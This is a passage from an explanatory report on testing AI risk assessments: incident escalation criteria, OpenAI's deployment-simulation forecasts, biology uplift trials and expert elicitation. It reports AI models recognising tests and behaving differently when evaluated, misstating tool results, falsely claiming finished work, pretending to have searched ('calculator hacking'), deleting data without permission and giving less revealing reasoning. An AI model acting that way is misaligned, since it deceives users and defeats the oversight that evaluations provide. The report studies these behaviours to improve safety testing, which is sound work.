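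The exercise was good at exposing gaps. In one case, thousands of people used the chatbot Grok to make sexualised images of others without their consent, peaking at about 6,700 images an hour. No single image would have been serious enough to escalate, so a rule applied to one incident at a time would miss the episode. Gomez and colleagues' criteria covered it because they group incidents with a common cause.

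They found similar gaps in existing law. California's law on advanced AI counts the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make the model work, as a critical safety incident only if the theft leads to harm such as death or injury. By then it may be too late to limit the damage. One clear counterexample shows that a rule has a gap, so ten cases can be plenty for this purpose.

However, ten cases can't show how often the criteria work. Gomez and colleagues designed the criteria, chose the incidents and classified them, all knowing how each incident had turned out. They also had no independent list of correct answers. In one case, OpenAI allegedly failed to alert the authorities about a user's violent conversations before that user carried out a school shooting. Gomez and colleagues discarded the case, reasoning that AI hadn't caused the attack, but another assessor might well have escalated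 it.

The severity ratings leave room for disagreement too. An incident normally has to reach level 4 on a five-point scale to count as severe. Gomez and colleagues escalated the Grok case because they judged the combined harm to be severe, but they report that it reached only level 3 in each category of harm when they applied the scale's numerical descriptions. A stricter reader of the same criteria could have decided not to escalate the case. Reviewers in the MIT pilot also agreed poorly on severity, so this step probably needs its own reliability test.

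Researchers could test whether the criteria pick out the incidents that need a wider response, though this would not show whether they can rate a system before it causes harm. People who did not help write the criteria could draw 100 incidents at random, including many minor ones, reduce each file to what was known in the first few days, and apply the criteria to it. A separate panel would decide, from what happened later, which incidents had needed help from other countries. The researchers could then count the serious incidents that the criteria missed and the minor ones they escalated.

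## How to record predictions before an AI release and check them afterwards

In a prospective test, assessors commit to their predictions before anyone knows the outcome, whereas assessors who rate past cases may already know it. Zhou, Casares and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable artificial intelligence*, give the example of a robot that fails to deliver a parcel. They care less about explaining the failure afterwards than about whether anyone could have anticipated it.

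A prospective test also counts false alarms, which the study of company filings could not do. Suppose a developer guesses at random whether each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour will become more or less common in its next model. About ten guesses will be right. If it recorded all 20 beforehand, readers can see that it did no better than chance. Otherwise, the developer could publish only the correct guesses.

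### What to fix before the release

Even a precisely worded prediction leaves room for adjustment once the results come in. A developer can prevent most such adjustments by settling five things beforehand.

1. List the outcomes. The list should include behaviours that the developer expects to stay rare, and the developer should later report on all of them.
2. Freeze the measuring procedure. If the developer grades answers more strictly after the release, an accurate forecast will look too low.
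3. Choose the scoring rule. A forecast can be closer than its rival in most categories and still have a worse average score, so a developer that chooses the rule later can pick the flattering one.
4. Write down the baselines as numbers. "Same rate as last time" is vague until the developer states the rate.
5. Set two publication dates, one for the forecasts and one for the results. An outside registry can time-stamp the forecasts. Without the second date, the developer could keep disappointing results to itself.

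### Why pre-release tests differ from real use

Developers already test their models before release, but the results may not predict how the models behave in real use. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report that reliable testing has become harder because models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in tests. Dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected before release.

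Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of the tasks it treats as real and in 0.2% of those it recognises as tests. If it recognises 90% of tests, the developer will measure a rate of 0.38%, about a fifth of what users will experience.

Models can recognise many tests. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2 classify records of its own work as tests or real use. It labelled at least 98.9% of the records from every group of traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. Many tests were recognisable by their format, such as an exam-style question. GPT-5.2 raised the subject less often when it wasn't asked. Its reasoning mentioned an evaluation in 1.2% to 26.8% of alignment tests, which check for behaviour such as deception, and in 0.018% of real conversations.

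Developers often choose test prompts that made earlier models misbehave. These prompts are useful for finding weaknesses, but the failure rate on them doesn't show how often users will see the same failure.

### How OpenAI simulates a release

Williams and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, used real conversations to narrow both gaps. Their method, deployment simulation, has five steps.

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model. Keep each one up to a message from the user and delete everything after it.
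2. Have the new model answer that message.
3. Search the answers for new kinds of misbehaviour, using an automated audit.
4. Fix the list of behaviours and the grading instructions, then measure how often each behaviour occurs. These rates are the forecasts.
5. After the release, grade real conversations with the new model in the same way and compare the rates.

The study covered about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four models, from GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-5.4 in March 2026. It tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour: 11 kinds of harmful content, such as harassment, and nine kinds of misaligned behaviour, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their forecasts before looking at the outcomes, which they measured over two weeks starting a week after the release. They reconstructed the forecasts for the earlier models afterwards.

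The simulation was compared with predictions based on OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts, which covers nine of the categories, and with predictions based on the previous model's rate.

### What the simulation predicted well

The simulation was good at predicting whether a behaviour would become more or less common. Williams and colleagues compared it with the difficult prompts in 13 cases where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation got the direction right in 12 cases (92%) and the difficult prompts in seven (54%). When GPT-5.1 replaced GPT-5, for example, results on the difficult prompts suggested that the new model would help with violent crime more often. The simulation pointed to a fall, and the rate in real use fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000 replies.

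The advantage is less certain than those percentages suggest. Three of the difficult prompts' six misses were for extremism, where the prompts produced no failures in any model and so predicted no change. Without those three cases, the simulation was right in nine of ten and the prompts in seven of ten. Only four of the 13 cases come from GPT-5.4, the only model whose forecasts were fixed before anyone saw the outcomes. A developer also can't know before a release which rates will change by a factor of 1.5, and across all 27 cases, including small changes, the simulation was right in 20 and the prompts in 16.

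The simulation's predicted rates also correlated with the actual rates, at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale across 60 forecasts (20 behaviours for each of three models). OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. If the true rate were 10 per 100,000, a forecast with that error would be either 15 or about 6.7 per 100,000.

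The audit would have caught a new behaviour in GPT-5.1 before release. The model sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something, which OpenAI calls calculator hacking. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues predicted that no new misaligned behaviour would occur more often than about once in 35,000 conversations, and their later audit found none. This finding depends on the audit noticing any behaviour that appears at least ten times in the sample. The GPT-5.1 result is weak evidence that it does, because it covers only one fairly common behaviour, caught in hindsight.

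### Where the simulation failed

The harder baseline to beat was "same rate as last time", which forecast that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as GPT-5.2. Williams and colleagues had registered the hypothesis that the simulation would beat it. The simulation scored better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. The test gave p = 0.66, which means that if the two methods were equally good, a result at least this favourable to the simulation would occur by chance about 66% of the time.

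| Behaviour | GPT-5.2's real rate | Simulation's forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Stating facts its own reasoning treats as untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |

*Rates per 100,000 replies, for six of the 20 categories.*

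The first three rows largely decided the result. The simulation gained about as much on tool results as it lost on invented facts, then lost more on calculator hacking. The less likely a forecast made the observed count, the more the scoring rule penalises it. Rare behaviours therefore have little influence on the total. The difference between the two forecasts for calculator hacking affected the total about 40 times as much as the difference for extremism. A developer that worries most about rare, serious behaviours should give them more weight and choose the weights before the release.

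The largest error was for calculator hacking. The simulation forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The forecast implied a drop of about 85% from GPT-5.2's real rate, but the rate more than tripled. Predicting no change from GPT-5.2 would also have been too low, but only by a factor of about three. Williams and colleagues accept that errors of this size limit how far anyone can rely on the method.

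They traced most of the error to differences between the simulation and the real product by also simulating GPT-5.4 on conversations that real users had begun with it. Because those users' messages came from the right period, any remaining gap between simulated and real rates had to come from the simulated environment. They estimate that with a perfect simulated environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. They have since fixed what they suspect was the main cause, a difference in how the simulation and ChatGPT generated answers.

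OpenAI defends the method by arguing that large changes matter most. The simulation was closer than a forecast of no change in eight of the 11 categories where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the other nine. The first result is encouraging because developers need warning of large changes. However, a forecast of no change is bound to miss by a factor of at least 1.5 in every category selected this way. The simulation is promising as a way to warn of large changes, but these results don't justify using it in place of the previous model's rates.

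### Why a correlation of 0.91 did not guarantee a gain

The behaviours' real rates in GPT-5.4 ranged almost 150-fold, from 2.2 to 322.3 per 100,000 replies. Any forecast that predicts high rates for common behaviours and low rates for rare ones will correlate strongly with rates this far apart. Similarly, last year's rainfall in 20 cities would correlate strongly with this year's if some of the cities were in deserts and others in rainforests.

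Williams and colleagues published enough figures to compare the simulation's predictions for GPT-5.4 with a forecast that simply reuses GPT-5.2's rates. On a logarithmic scale, the correlation with the real rates is about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for GPT-5.2's rates. The median error is a factor of about 1.5 for both. The simulation therefore predicted which behaviours were common, but about as well as the previous model's rates did.

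Correlation also doesn't detect an error that affects every forecast equally. If every predicted rate were half the real one, the correlation on a logarithmic scale would still be 1. Developers should therefore publish the error for each behaviour, with the baseline's error next to it.

### Why the evidence needs outside checks

OpenAI built the method, ran the test and holds the data. Independent studies of violence risk tools found weaker results than the designers' own studies did, so outsiders should repeat OpenAI's test before anyone relies on the method. In OpenAI's favour, its researchers registered their forecasts with an outside service and published results that weakened their case.

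Williams and colleagues registered their first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, more than three weeks after the measurement period had ended. Readers therefore have to trust the team's statement that none of its members looked at the outcomes until 21 April.

| Forecasts | Against "same rate as last time" | Against difficult prompts |
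|---|---|---|
| Registered before release | p = 0.64 | p = 0.13 |
| Registered after the update | p = 0.20 | p = 0.006 |
| After correcting errors in the baselines | p = 0.66 | p = 0.047 |

The forecasts that the team fixed before the release did not clearly beat either rival. Baselines need checking too. The April registration gave GPT-5.2's rate of invented facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, and that one copying mistake made the simulation's average score look better than the baseline's when it was worse. Because the team made its corrections after seeing the outcomes, it doesn't treat the final result against the difficult prompts as confirmation.

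**Grading.** GPT-5 graded both the simulated and the real answers. If it missed half of all harassment each time, the forecast could match the outcome while both figures were half the true rate. People could check for this by grading a sample of answers from before and after the release. For misaligned behaviour, the grader also reads the model's reasoning, which may become less revealing. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that this newer model's reasoning contains less incriminating information than its predecessors' did.

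The outcomes also do not measure harm directly, since a grader can record that an answer breaks OpenAI's rules but not whether anyone suffered. The study left out business customers, conversations with attached files and users who had not agreed to share their data. It did not test whether OpenAI's Preparedness Framework assigns models the right capability level.

Conversations with earlier models can't show how people will use an ability those models lacked. The method also tests only a single reply, so it could miss problems that build up as a user responds, although early experiments with longer simulations didn't improve the forecasts much. Rates also drift with the same model, and the typical variation between weeks was larger than the typical change from one model to the next. A developer that could choose the weeks afterwards could pick ones that gave a good result.

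A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million. OpenAI puts the practical limit of its experiments at failures that occur in about one in 200,000 messages, so forecasts of rare catastrophes need other methods.

**Recognition of tests.** GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1% of simulated chats as tests, about the same share as for real conversations. Coding work is harder to simulate because the model edits files and uses other programs, whose responses another model has to imitate. When OpenAI simulated GPT-6 Astra's work on its employees' coding tasks, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of cases, against 0.76% in the original records. This comparison is rough because the original records came from several models. OpenAI prefers to measure how often a model can pick the real record from a pair. The model chose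 the simulated record 42.6% of the time, and would choose it 50% of the time if the simulation were perfect.

Apollo Research tested Astra separately and saw signs that the model recognised the test in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how long it reasoned. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment. Removing the samples where a model mentions a test helps only partly, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

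### What outsiders can do with public data

Outsiders, who don't have OpenAI's conversations, can use WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. Users agreed to share their chats in return for free access to older OpenAI models. Williams and colleagues had each of three newer models answer 100,000 of these conversations and compared the results with real use.

The average error was a factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with OpenAI's recent data. Predictions from WildChat also correctly identified which of two models would behave better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That accuracy is weak but useful to an auditor with nothing better. Outside auditors usually can't see a model's reasoning either. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error for misaligned behaviour from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, though the difference could be due to chance.

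WildChat consists of ChatGPT conversations, so it may suit OpenAI's models better than other companies'. An auditor could use it to publish a forecast, but only the developer can measure what happens in real use. A regulator that wants independent checks would need to give auditors access to the outcomes, or at least have someone outside the company grade a sample.

### What system cards have published

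The forum post *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* argues that safety tests should be "forecasts with post-release scorecards". OpenAI has made more progress with the forecasts than with the scorecards in its system cards, the safety documents it publishes with new models.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) estimates that 0.056% of the model's replies would break the rules on harassment. OpenAI warned that the method was experimental and sometimes significantly biased.

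OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) includes forecasts for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of three new models. OpenAI expected it to produce about as much disallowed content as GPT-5.5, but predicted two statistically significant changes, a 40% rise in sexual content and a fall of roughly 40% in harmful replies about mental health. Simulating GPT-5.5 on its own conversations gave a median error of a factor of 1.2, which suggests a more realistic simulation but doesn't test the forecasts for the new model.

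The July card should also have been the first chance to check the April forecasts. OpenAI wrote that it could not do so fairly because it had changed the simulation too much, and promised to make such checks a priority. For example, it forecast a harassment rate of 56 per 100,000 for GPT-5.5 in April and 8.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol in July, but found no significant difference when it simulated both models in July. Most of the apparent improvement therefore probably came from changes in the method or the sample of conversations. Mowshowitz also complains in *GPT-5.6*, a review of the July card, that many measurements can't be compared with those in earlier cards.

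In September, OpenAI published a forecast of how GPT-6 Astra would behave when used by its own staff. In simulations of 54,218 coding tasks, monitors raised serious flags, for actions such as deleting data without permission, 34 times for Astra and 73 times for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI could later check the forecast by comparing flag rates on similar real tasks. But the card's chapters on model safety and alignment don't compare the July forecasts with GPT-5.6 Sol's behaviour after release.

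OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) and *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), both from October, do not include a forecast of disallowed content in their model safety chapters, although the July card did.

### A template for a prediction entry

A system card could contain one entry like this for each behaviour. The figures are invented.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Behaviour | The model claims to have finished a task that it has not finished |
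| Cases covered | Replies in consumer chat, without attached files, before other safeguards act |
| Measuring procedure | Named grading model with archived instructions; people check 300 flagged and 3,000 unflagged replies, before and after release |
| Forecast | 180 per 100,000 replies, with a 90% chance of a rate between 140 and 230 |
| Baseline | 250 per 100,000, the previous model's rate |
| Scoring rule | Average logarithmic score across all listed behaviours, plus the error factor for each |
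| Outcome period | Days 8 to 21 after release; 400,000 random replies |
| Decision | Delay the release if the forecast is above 300 |
| Dates | Forecast registered on 1 March, release on 8 March, results due by 30 April |
| Outside check | An independent evaluator regrades a sample of the real replies |
| Result, added later | 225 per 100,000; forecast wrong by a factor of 1.25, baseline by 1.11 |

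In this example, the result fell within the predicted range, but the previous model's rate predicted it better. A reader who saw only the forecast and the result would probably have been impressed by the forecast.

If the developer changes the model after registering a forecast, it should add a new forecast and leave the old one visible. A missing result should count as a failed prediction, just as a missing day counts against a bank under the Basel rules. When the developer improves its measuring procedure, it should run both the old and new versions on the same conversations, as the EPSS developers did when they compared versions of their model. If OpenAI had kept its April procedure running on a small sample, it might have been able to check the GPT-5.5 forecasts in July.

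## How to test a framework when the harm has never happened

A developer has no past cases to learn from when it tries to predict whether its new model will help someone cause an epidemic. By contrast, it can find out within weeks whether the model claims to have finished tasks that it hasn't. Jackson and colleagues compare the problem with flood risk, where researchers can check a risk model against flood records. Risk models of AI catastrophes are meant to help prevent the events that would test them. The 22 experts at the workshop behind the paper suggested ways to test parts of a risk model, but they did not solve this problem.

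### What zero incidents can prove

An absence of harm is evidence too, and its strength depends on how many chances the harm had to occur. Suppose 300 independent deployments of an AI system run for a year without a serious accident. If each had a chance *p* of an accident, the chance of seeing none is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 1%. A risk above 1% would therefore have caused at least one accident more than 95% of the time. Statisticians use a shortcut called the rule of three:

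95% upper limit ≈ 3 ÷ number of independent trials without an event

The result is only an upper limit, so the true risk could be 1 in 150 or 1 in a billion. Setting a very low limit also takes an enormous number of trials. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) cites a US aviation rule that failures which would prevent a safe flight and landing must happen less than once per billion flight hours. To show this from flight records alone, a manufacturer would need three billion hours without such a failure, or about 342,000 years of nonstop flying by one aircraft.

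AI deployments are rarely independent. If the 300 deployments run on only ten different models, and a dangerous fault in a model would affect every product built on it, there are really ten trials. The upper limit is then about 26% instead of 1%. (With so few trials, the exact formula gives a slightly lower figure than the shortcut.)

The 300 deployments also differ from one another. If 290 of them check spelling and ten control laboratory equipment, the record shows little about the risk in laboratories, and even less about next year's model, which may have abilities that none of the 300 had.

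For epidemics, it is natural to count each year as one trial. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median expert put the annual risk of a large human-caused epidemic at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if language models gained certain abilities. Ten years without such an epidemic would show only that the annual risk is probably below 26%. It would take about 200 such years to rule out a risk of 1.5%, and about 1,000 to rule out 0.3%.

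### Testing one link with a controlled trial

Risk models usually break a catastrophe into a chain of steps, and researchers can test some of the steps safely. In a model with invented figures, 20 people a year try to make a dangerous virus, 1% of them succeed in the laboratory, and 5% of those successes lead to an epidemic. That gives 20 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.01 epidemics a year, or one a century.

An *uplift study* can test the middle figure. Researchers randomly assign people to do a harmless version of the task with or without access to an AI model, then compare how well the two groups do. Jackson and colleagues call this kind of check *partial validation* because it tests only one component of the risk model.

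*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of this kind in biology. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked on five tasks that stand in for the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use the internet but no language models, while the others could use both the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters.

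Four of the 77 people with language models completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). Benchmarks had suggested a larger effect. METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI models and had a researcher on the trial, reports that OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. A framework that used such scores to measure what novices can do in a laboratory would probably have overrated the models of the time.

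The models may still have helped. With so few successes, the true success rate with language models could plausibly be anywhere from a quarter of the rate without them to 2.6 times as high. The advantage could plausibly be about six or seven percentage points, so a developer that had promised an advantage of at most five points could not have confirmed it with this trial. Researchers would need more than 600 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the 6.6% rate.

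Hong and colleagues also found signs that language models helped modestly. On 21 of the 22 steps they tracked, the language model group had a higher completion rate. Pooling the tasks, they estimated that language models raised the success rate on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the main result. In the invented chain, a factor of 1.4 would raise the risk from 1 epidemic a century to 1.4, and a factor of 2.62 would raise it to 2.6.

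Results like these go out of date quickly. METR notes that four new frontier models came out while the trial was running, and proposes running trials about twice a year. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* analyses the participants' conversations and finds that the 2025 models made important mistakes that 2026 models no longer make. A repeat of the trial could therefore find a larger effect.

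METR also doesn't know whether such trials overstate or understate how much the models would help people outside a study. Participants may be slow to learn how to use them, and 40% of those with access never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a failed experiment might have helped.

A trial with novices can't test the other links, such as how many people would try to cause an epidemic or what a team of experts could do. Even for the same attack, a model can help more with one kind of task than another. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, reports that a model's effect on scientific accuracy often did not match its effect on practical planning.

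### Counting near-misses

A *precursor* is an event that could have led to the harm but didn't. Precursors are more common than the harm itself, so they can contradict a risk model much sooner.

Suppose a risk model predicts that people will get past a developer's safeguards and obtain dangerous instructions five times a year, and that 1 in 1,000 of these cases will end in disaster. Investigators then find 30 cases in a year. The prediction of five cases is clearly too low, even though no disaster has occurred, and correcting it raises the expected rate from one disaster in 200 years to one in about 33. The 1 in 1,000 figure is still a guess, and if it is wrong by a factor of ten, the expected rate will be too.

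As with recorded harm, the count depends on how hard people look, so a risk model should predict how many cases a specified monitoring system will detect.

The main obstacle for AI is that near-misses are poorly documented, as Jackson and colleagues report. Workshop participants pointed to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects reports because companies were reluctant to share them directly with regulators. The participants wanted a similar body for AI, independent of government and industry. They also suggested legal protection for those who disclose a danger before a fix exists, since a company's report of a near-miss could be used as evidence in a lawsuit against it.

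### Changing the inputs

*Sensitivity analysis* means varying one input at a time and recording how much the result changes. The next table shows the results for the invented chain, which gives one epidemic a century with the original figures.

| Input | Original figure | Plausible range | Epidemics per century |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who try each year | 20 | 5 to 80 | 0.25 to 4 |
| Share who succeed in the laboratory | 1% | 0.5% to 2% | 0.5 to 2 |
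| Share of successes that lead to an epidemic | 5% | 1% to 25% | 0.2 to 5 |

In this case, an uplift study can test only the input that matters least. To improve the estimate, a funder should first pay for research on the last input, if anyone can think of a safe way to do it.

Sensitivity analysis should also cover how the inputs depend on each other. Suppose an attack has four steps and an attacker has a 50% chance of completing each. The attack succeeds about 6% of the time if the steps are independent, but 50% of the time if anyone who can complete one step can complete them all. Jackson and colleagues write that most current risk models assume independence, although a language model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it.

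A stable result can still be wrong. If the designers left out the most likely route to a catastrophe, changing the inputs they included will not reveal the omission.

### Comparing independently built models

Two teams can model the same danger separately and compare their answers. Jackson and colleagues argue that agreement should raise confidence, and that disagreement helps identify the assumptions that matter most. They add that two models can disagree about the total damage and still rank three safeguards in the same order, which may be enough for a decision. The teams that analysed the ammonia store similarly agreed on which accidents mattered most but not on how often they would happen.

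As with assessors, agreement is less convincing if both teams rely on the same threat reports, experts and benchmark.

Jackson and colleagues also suggest averaging several models, as weather forecasters do. The weather method they describe gives more weight to models that have predicted well, but models of AI catastrophes have no such record. Averaging these models doesn't test them, although the spread between their results gives a rough minimum for the uncertainty.

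### Scoring experts on questions with known answers

When data are lacking, risk models rely on expert judgment, and some experts are much better than others at judging how much they know. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a way to measure this. Each expert answers test questions whose answers the organisers know or will soon learn, giving for each a range that should contain the true answer 90% of the time. Experts whose ranges are accurate and narrow get more weight on the question nobody can check.

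Suppose three experts are asked to estimate how many of 1,000 attempted break-ins to hospital computers would succeed with an AI model's help. They first answer ten test questions.

| Expert | True answers inside the range | Width of ranges | Weight | Answer to the real question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 of 10 | Moderate | 0.8 | 20 |
| B | 4 of 10 | Narrow | 0 | 200 |
| C | 9 of 10 | Wide | 0.2 | 60 |

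An expert whose ranges really did contain the truth 90% of the time would have only about a 1 in 7,000 chance of doing as badly as B. A simple average of the three answers is 93, but the weighted average is 28. (The weights here are invented. Cooke's full method calculates them from the scores, and combines the experts' whole ranges instead of single figures.)

The method assumes that people who answer the test questions well will also answer the real one well. This is reasonable if the test questions are about last year's hospital break-ins, but doubtful if they are about general knowledge.

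*Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) used questions with known answers to test panels of language models acting as experts. The panels estimated how often an AI agent had succeeded on a hacking benchmark, given the results of other agents. For the two most advanced models tested, the average error was 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points, compared with 12.3 to 20.0 points for guessing the average of the other results. But the panels' plausible ranges contained the true value in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark, so they shouldn't be read as 90% ranges.

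These results justify some trust in the panels' estimates of benchmark scores. They are much weaker evidence that the panels can estimate how many criminals will adopt an AI tool or how much damage those criminals will do. Jackson and colleagues also warn of circularity when language models estimate the dangers of language models, particularly if more capable models detect that they are being used in a risk assessment.

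### How forecasts about AI have turned out

Before the results of the laboratory trial were known, 77 people predicted how many participants in each group would complete the core tasks. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, compares the predictions with the results. Superforecasters are people with a record of accurate forecasts.

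| Median forecast | Internet only | With language models |
|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% |
| **Actual result** | **6.6%** | **5.2%** |

The median forecaster expected language models to more than double the success rate, and overestimated the result for the group using them by a factor of five. The virologists, who knew most about the laboratory work, were furthest off. This is one trial with few forecasters of each type, so it doesn't show that superforecasters are generally better than virologists on such questions. But it is a good reason to ask for an expert's forecasting record before relying on their probabilities.

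Parry and colleagues note that AI models' benchmark scores have risen faster than most forecasters expected. Forecasters seem to have underestimated test scores but overestimated how much the models would help in practice, so lowering all their forecasts would make the ones about test scores less accurate.

The same 77 people estimated the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion in damage. The median was 0.3%, but the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. If no such outbreak happens in 2028, we will learn almost nothing about which estimates were closer, because that outcome is 99% likely even if the true chance of an outbreak is 1%.

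The optimists and pessimists also did not differ very clearly in how accurately they predicted the trial. The 15 people who predicted its results best had a median outbreak forecast of 0.18%. After learning the results, 65 of the 77 answered again. Of these, 26 lowered their outbreak forecast, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

Some of their other forecasts are easier to check. They expected 7% of the language model group to succeed if someone repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. They also said their median outbreak forecast would rise to 0.7% if a repeat found success rates of 25% with language models and 5% without. If a repeat does find those rates, we can check whether the forecasters raise their estimate as they said they would, even though we can't check the 0.7% directly.

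A much larger set of forecasts may become checkable in the early 2030s. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts gave probabilities for how severe the harm from each type of AI risk would be over five years. They did so for two scenarios, one of which assumes pragmatic efforts to reduce the risks. Scorers will have to decide which scenario came closer to what happened, preferably by a rule fixed in advance.

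### A ransomware model and its untested parts

The research organisation SaferAI has built some of the most detailed quantitative models of AI risk. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, describe nine models of cyberattacks. One covers ransomware attacks on small companies, in which criminals lock a company's files, steal its data and demand payment:

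expected annual damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

The researchers first estimated each factor for a world where criminals get no real help from AI. Nine cybersecurity experts then estimated how the factors would change if attackers had an AI model that could solve particular tasks from two hacking benchmarks. Each expert made 50 estimates, discussed them with the others and revised them. A simulation combined the answers into a range for the total damage.

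Cybersecurity should be one of the easier areas to model. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) notes that cyber experts can draw on decades of incident data, while experts on biological attacks have to reason about events that haven't occurred. Even so, outcomes support only part of the ransomware model.

| Input | Source | Checks so far |
|---|---|---|
| All four factors without AI | Past incidents, threat reports and case studies | One expert's review; the data are sparse and sources often disagree |
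| What the AI model can do | Scores on two hacking benchmarks | Measured directly, but only in test conditions |
| All four factors with AI | Nine experts' estimates | Comparison with language models' estimates |
| Safeguards on the AI model | Left out, on the assumption that attackers have full access | None |

The third row determines how much damage the model attributes to AI, but Murray and colleagues acknowledge that no objective data link benchmark scores to changes in any of these factors. Language models' probability estimates were within 6% of the experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. In some cases the experts' estimate of the increase in total risk was more than ten times the language models' estimate.

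Consistency checks caught mistakes without outcome data. One expert gave a figure that was a third of the starting value, apparently because the expert had overlooked that value. The language models sometimes predicted less extra risk from a more capable AI model than from a less capable one, even though the more capable model could do everything the other could.

Lorenz and Fritz repeated the ransomware exercise with their own language model panels and found a consistent gap between the panels and the experts on one question. They traced it to ambiguous wording, and the gap closed when they clarified the question. The result is useful but not fully independent, because Fritz also co-wrote the SaferAI report.

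The remaining test is to wait and compare the prediction with what happens. Murray, Barrett and colleagues suggest that if a risk model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and yearly figures show no change, its builders should review it. This is feasible for ransomware, although the builders would have to allow for better defences, which the current risk models leave out. They would also need to state which AI models criminals were using, since the prediction depends on what those AI models can do.

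### The argument over untested numbers

Critics of such models worry that a precise figure looks more reliable than it is. For this reason, participants in a workshop described by Jackson and colleagues doubted that extra detail is worthwhile when data are poor. Warnings may not help much, since many companies use CVSS scores to predict attacks even though the manual advises against it, and they would be even more tempted to rely on a damage estimate in dollars.

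The modellers disagree about how soon people can use the numbers. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact figures for now. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), an earlier study of the same approach, presents its results as preliminary but suggests using them as indicative probabilities for future AI models.

Defenders reply that nobody can avoid making an estimate, because a company that releases a model has decided that the risk is acceptable, whether or not it writes down a figure. Murray and colleagues argue that published numbers let experts find exactly where they disagree. If one expert expects AI to double the number of attackers and another expects no change, they can look for evidence on that. If both write that AI will "significantly" increase the risk, they may never notice that they disagree.

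The defenders are right that an explicit estimate is better than a hidden one, but only if readers can see how uncertain it is. In the invented chain, the headline figure was one epidemic a century, but it could be as low as one in 4,000 years if all three inputs are at the low end of their ranges, or as high as one every two and a half years if they are at the high end. A company that published only "one a century" would mislead a regulator whose limit was two a century, because the evidence can't show which side of the limit the true risk is on.

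The same chain can still support a more modest decision. Suppose a safeguard halves the share of people who succeed in the laboratory and changes nothing else. It then halves the risk, whether the true figure is one epidemic every 4,000 years or one every 2.5 years. An uplift study could test whether the safeguard does halve the share who succeed.

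## How to allow for harm that the assessment itself prevented

An effective safeguard can make the accurate rating that prompted it look wrong. Suppose 100 AI systems rated high-risk would cause 20 serious harms in a year if nobody intervened, and 100 rated low-risk would cause 10. Because of the rating, owners of the high-risk systems add human review, which halves the harms from those systems. A year later, researchers find 10 harms in each group and conclude that the rating is worthless, although the high-risk systems would have caused twice as many harms without the review. If the review had prevented three-quarters of the harms, the high-risk group would have had only 5 and looked safer than the low-risk group.

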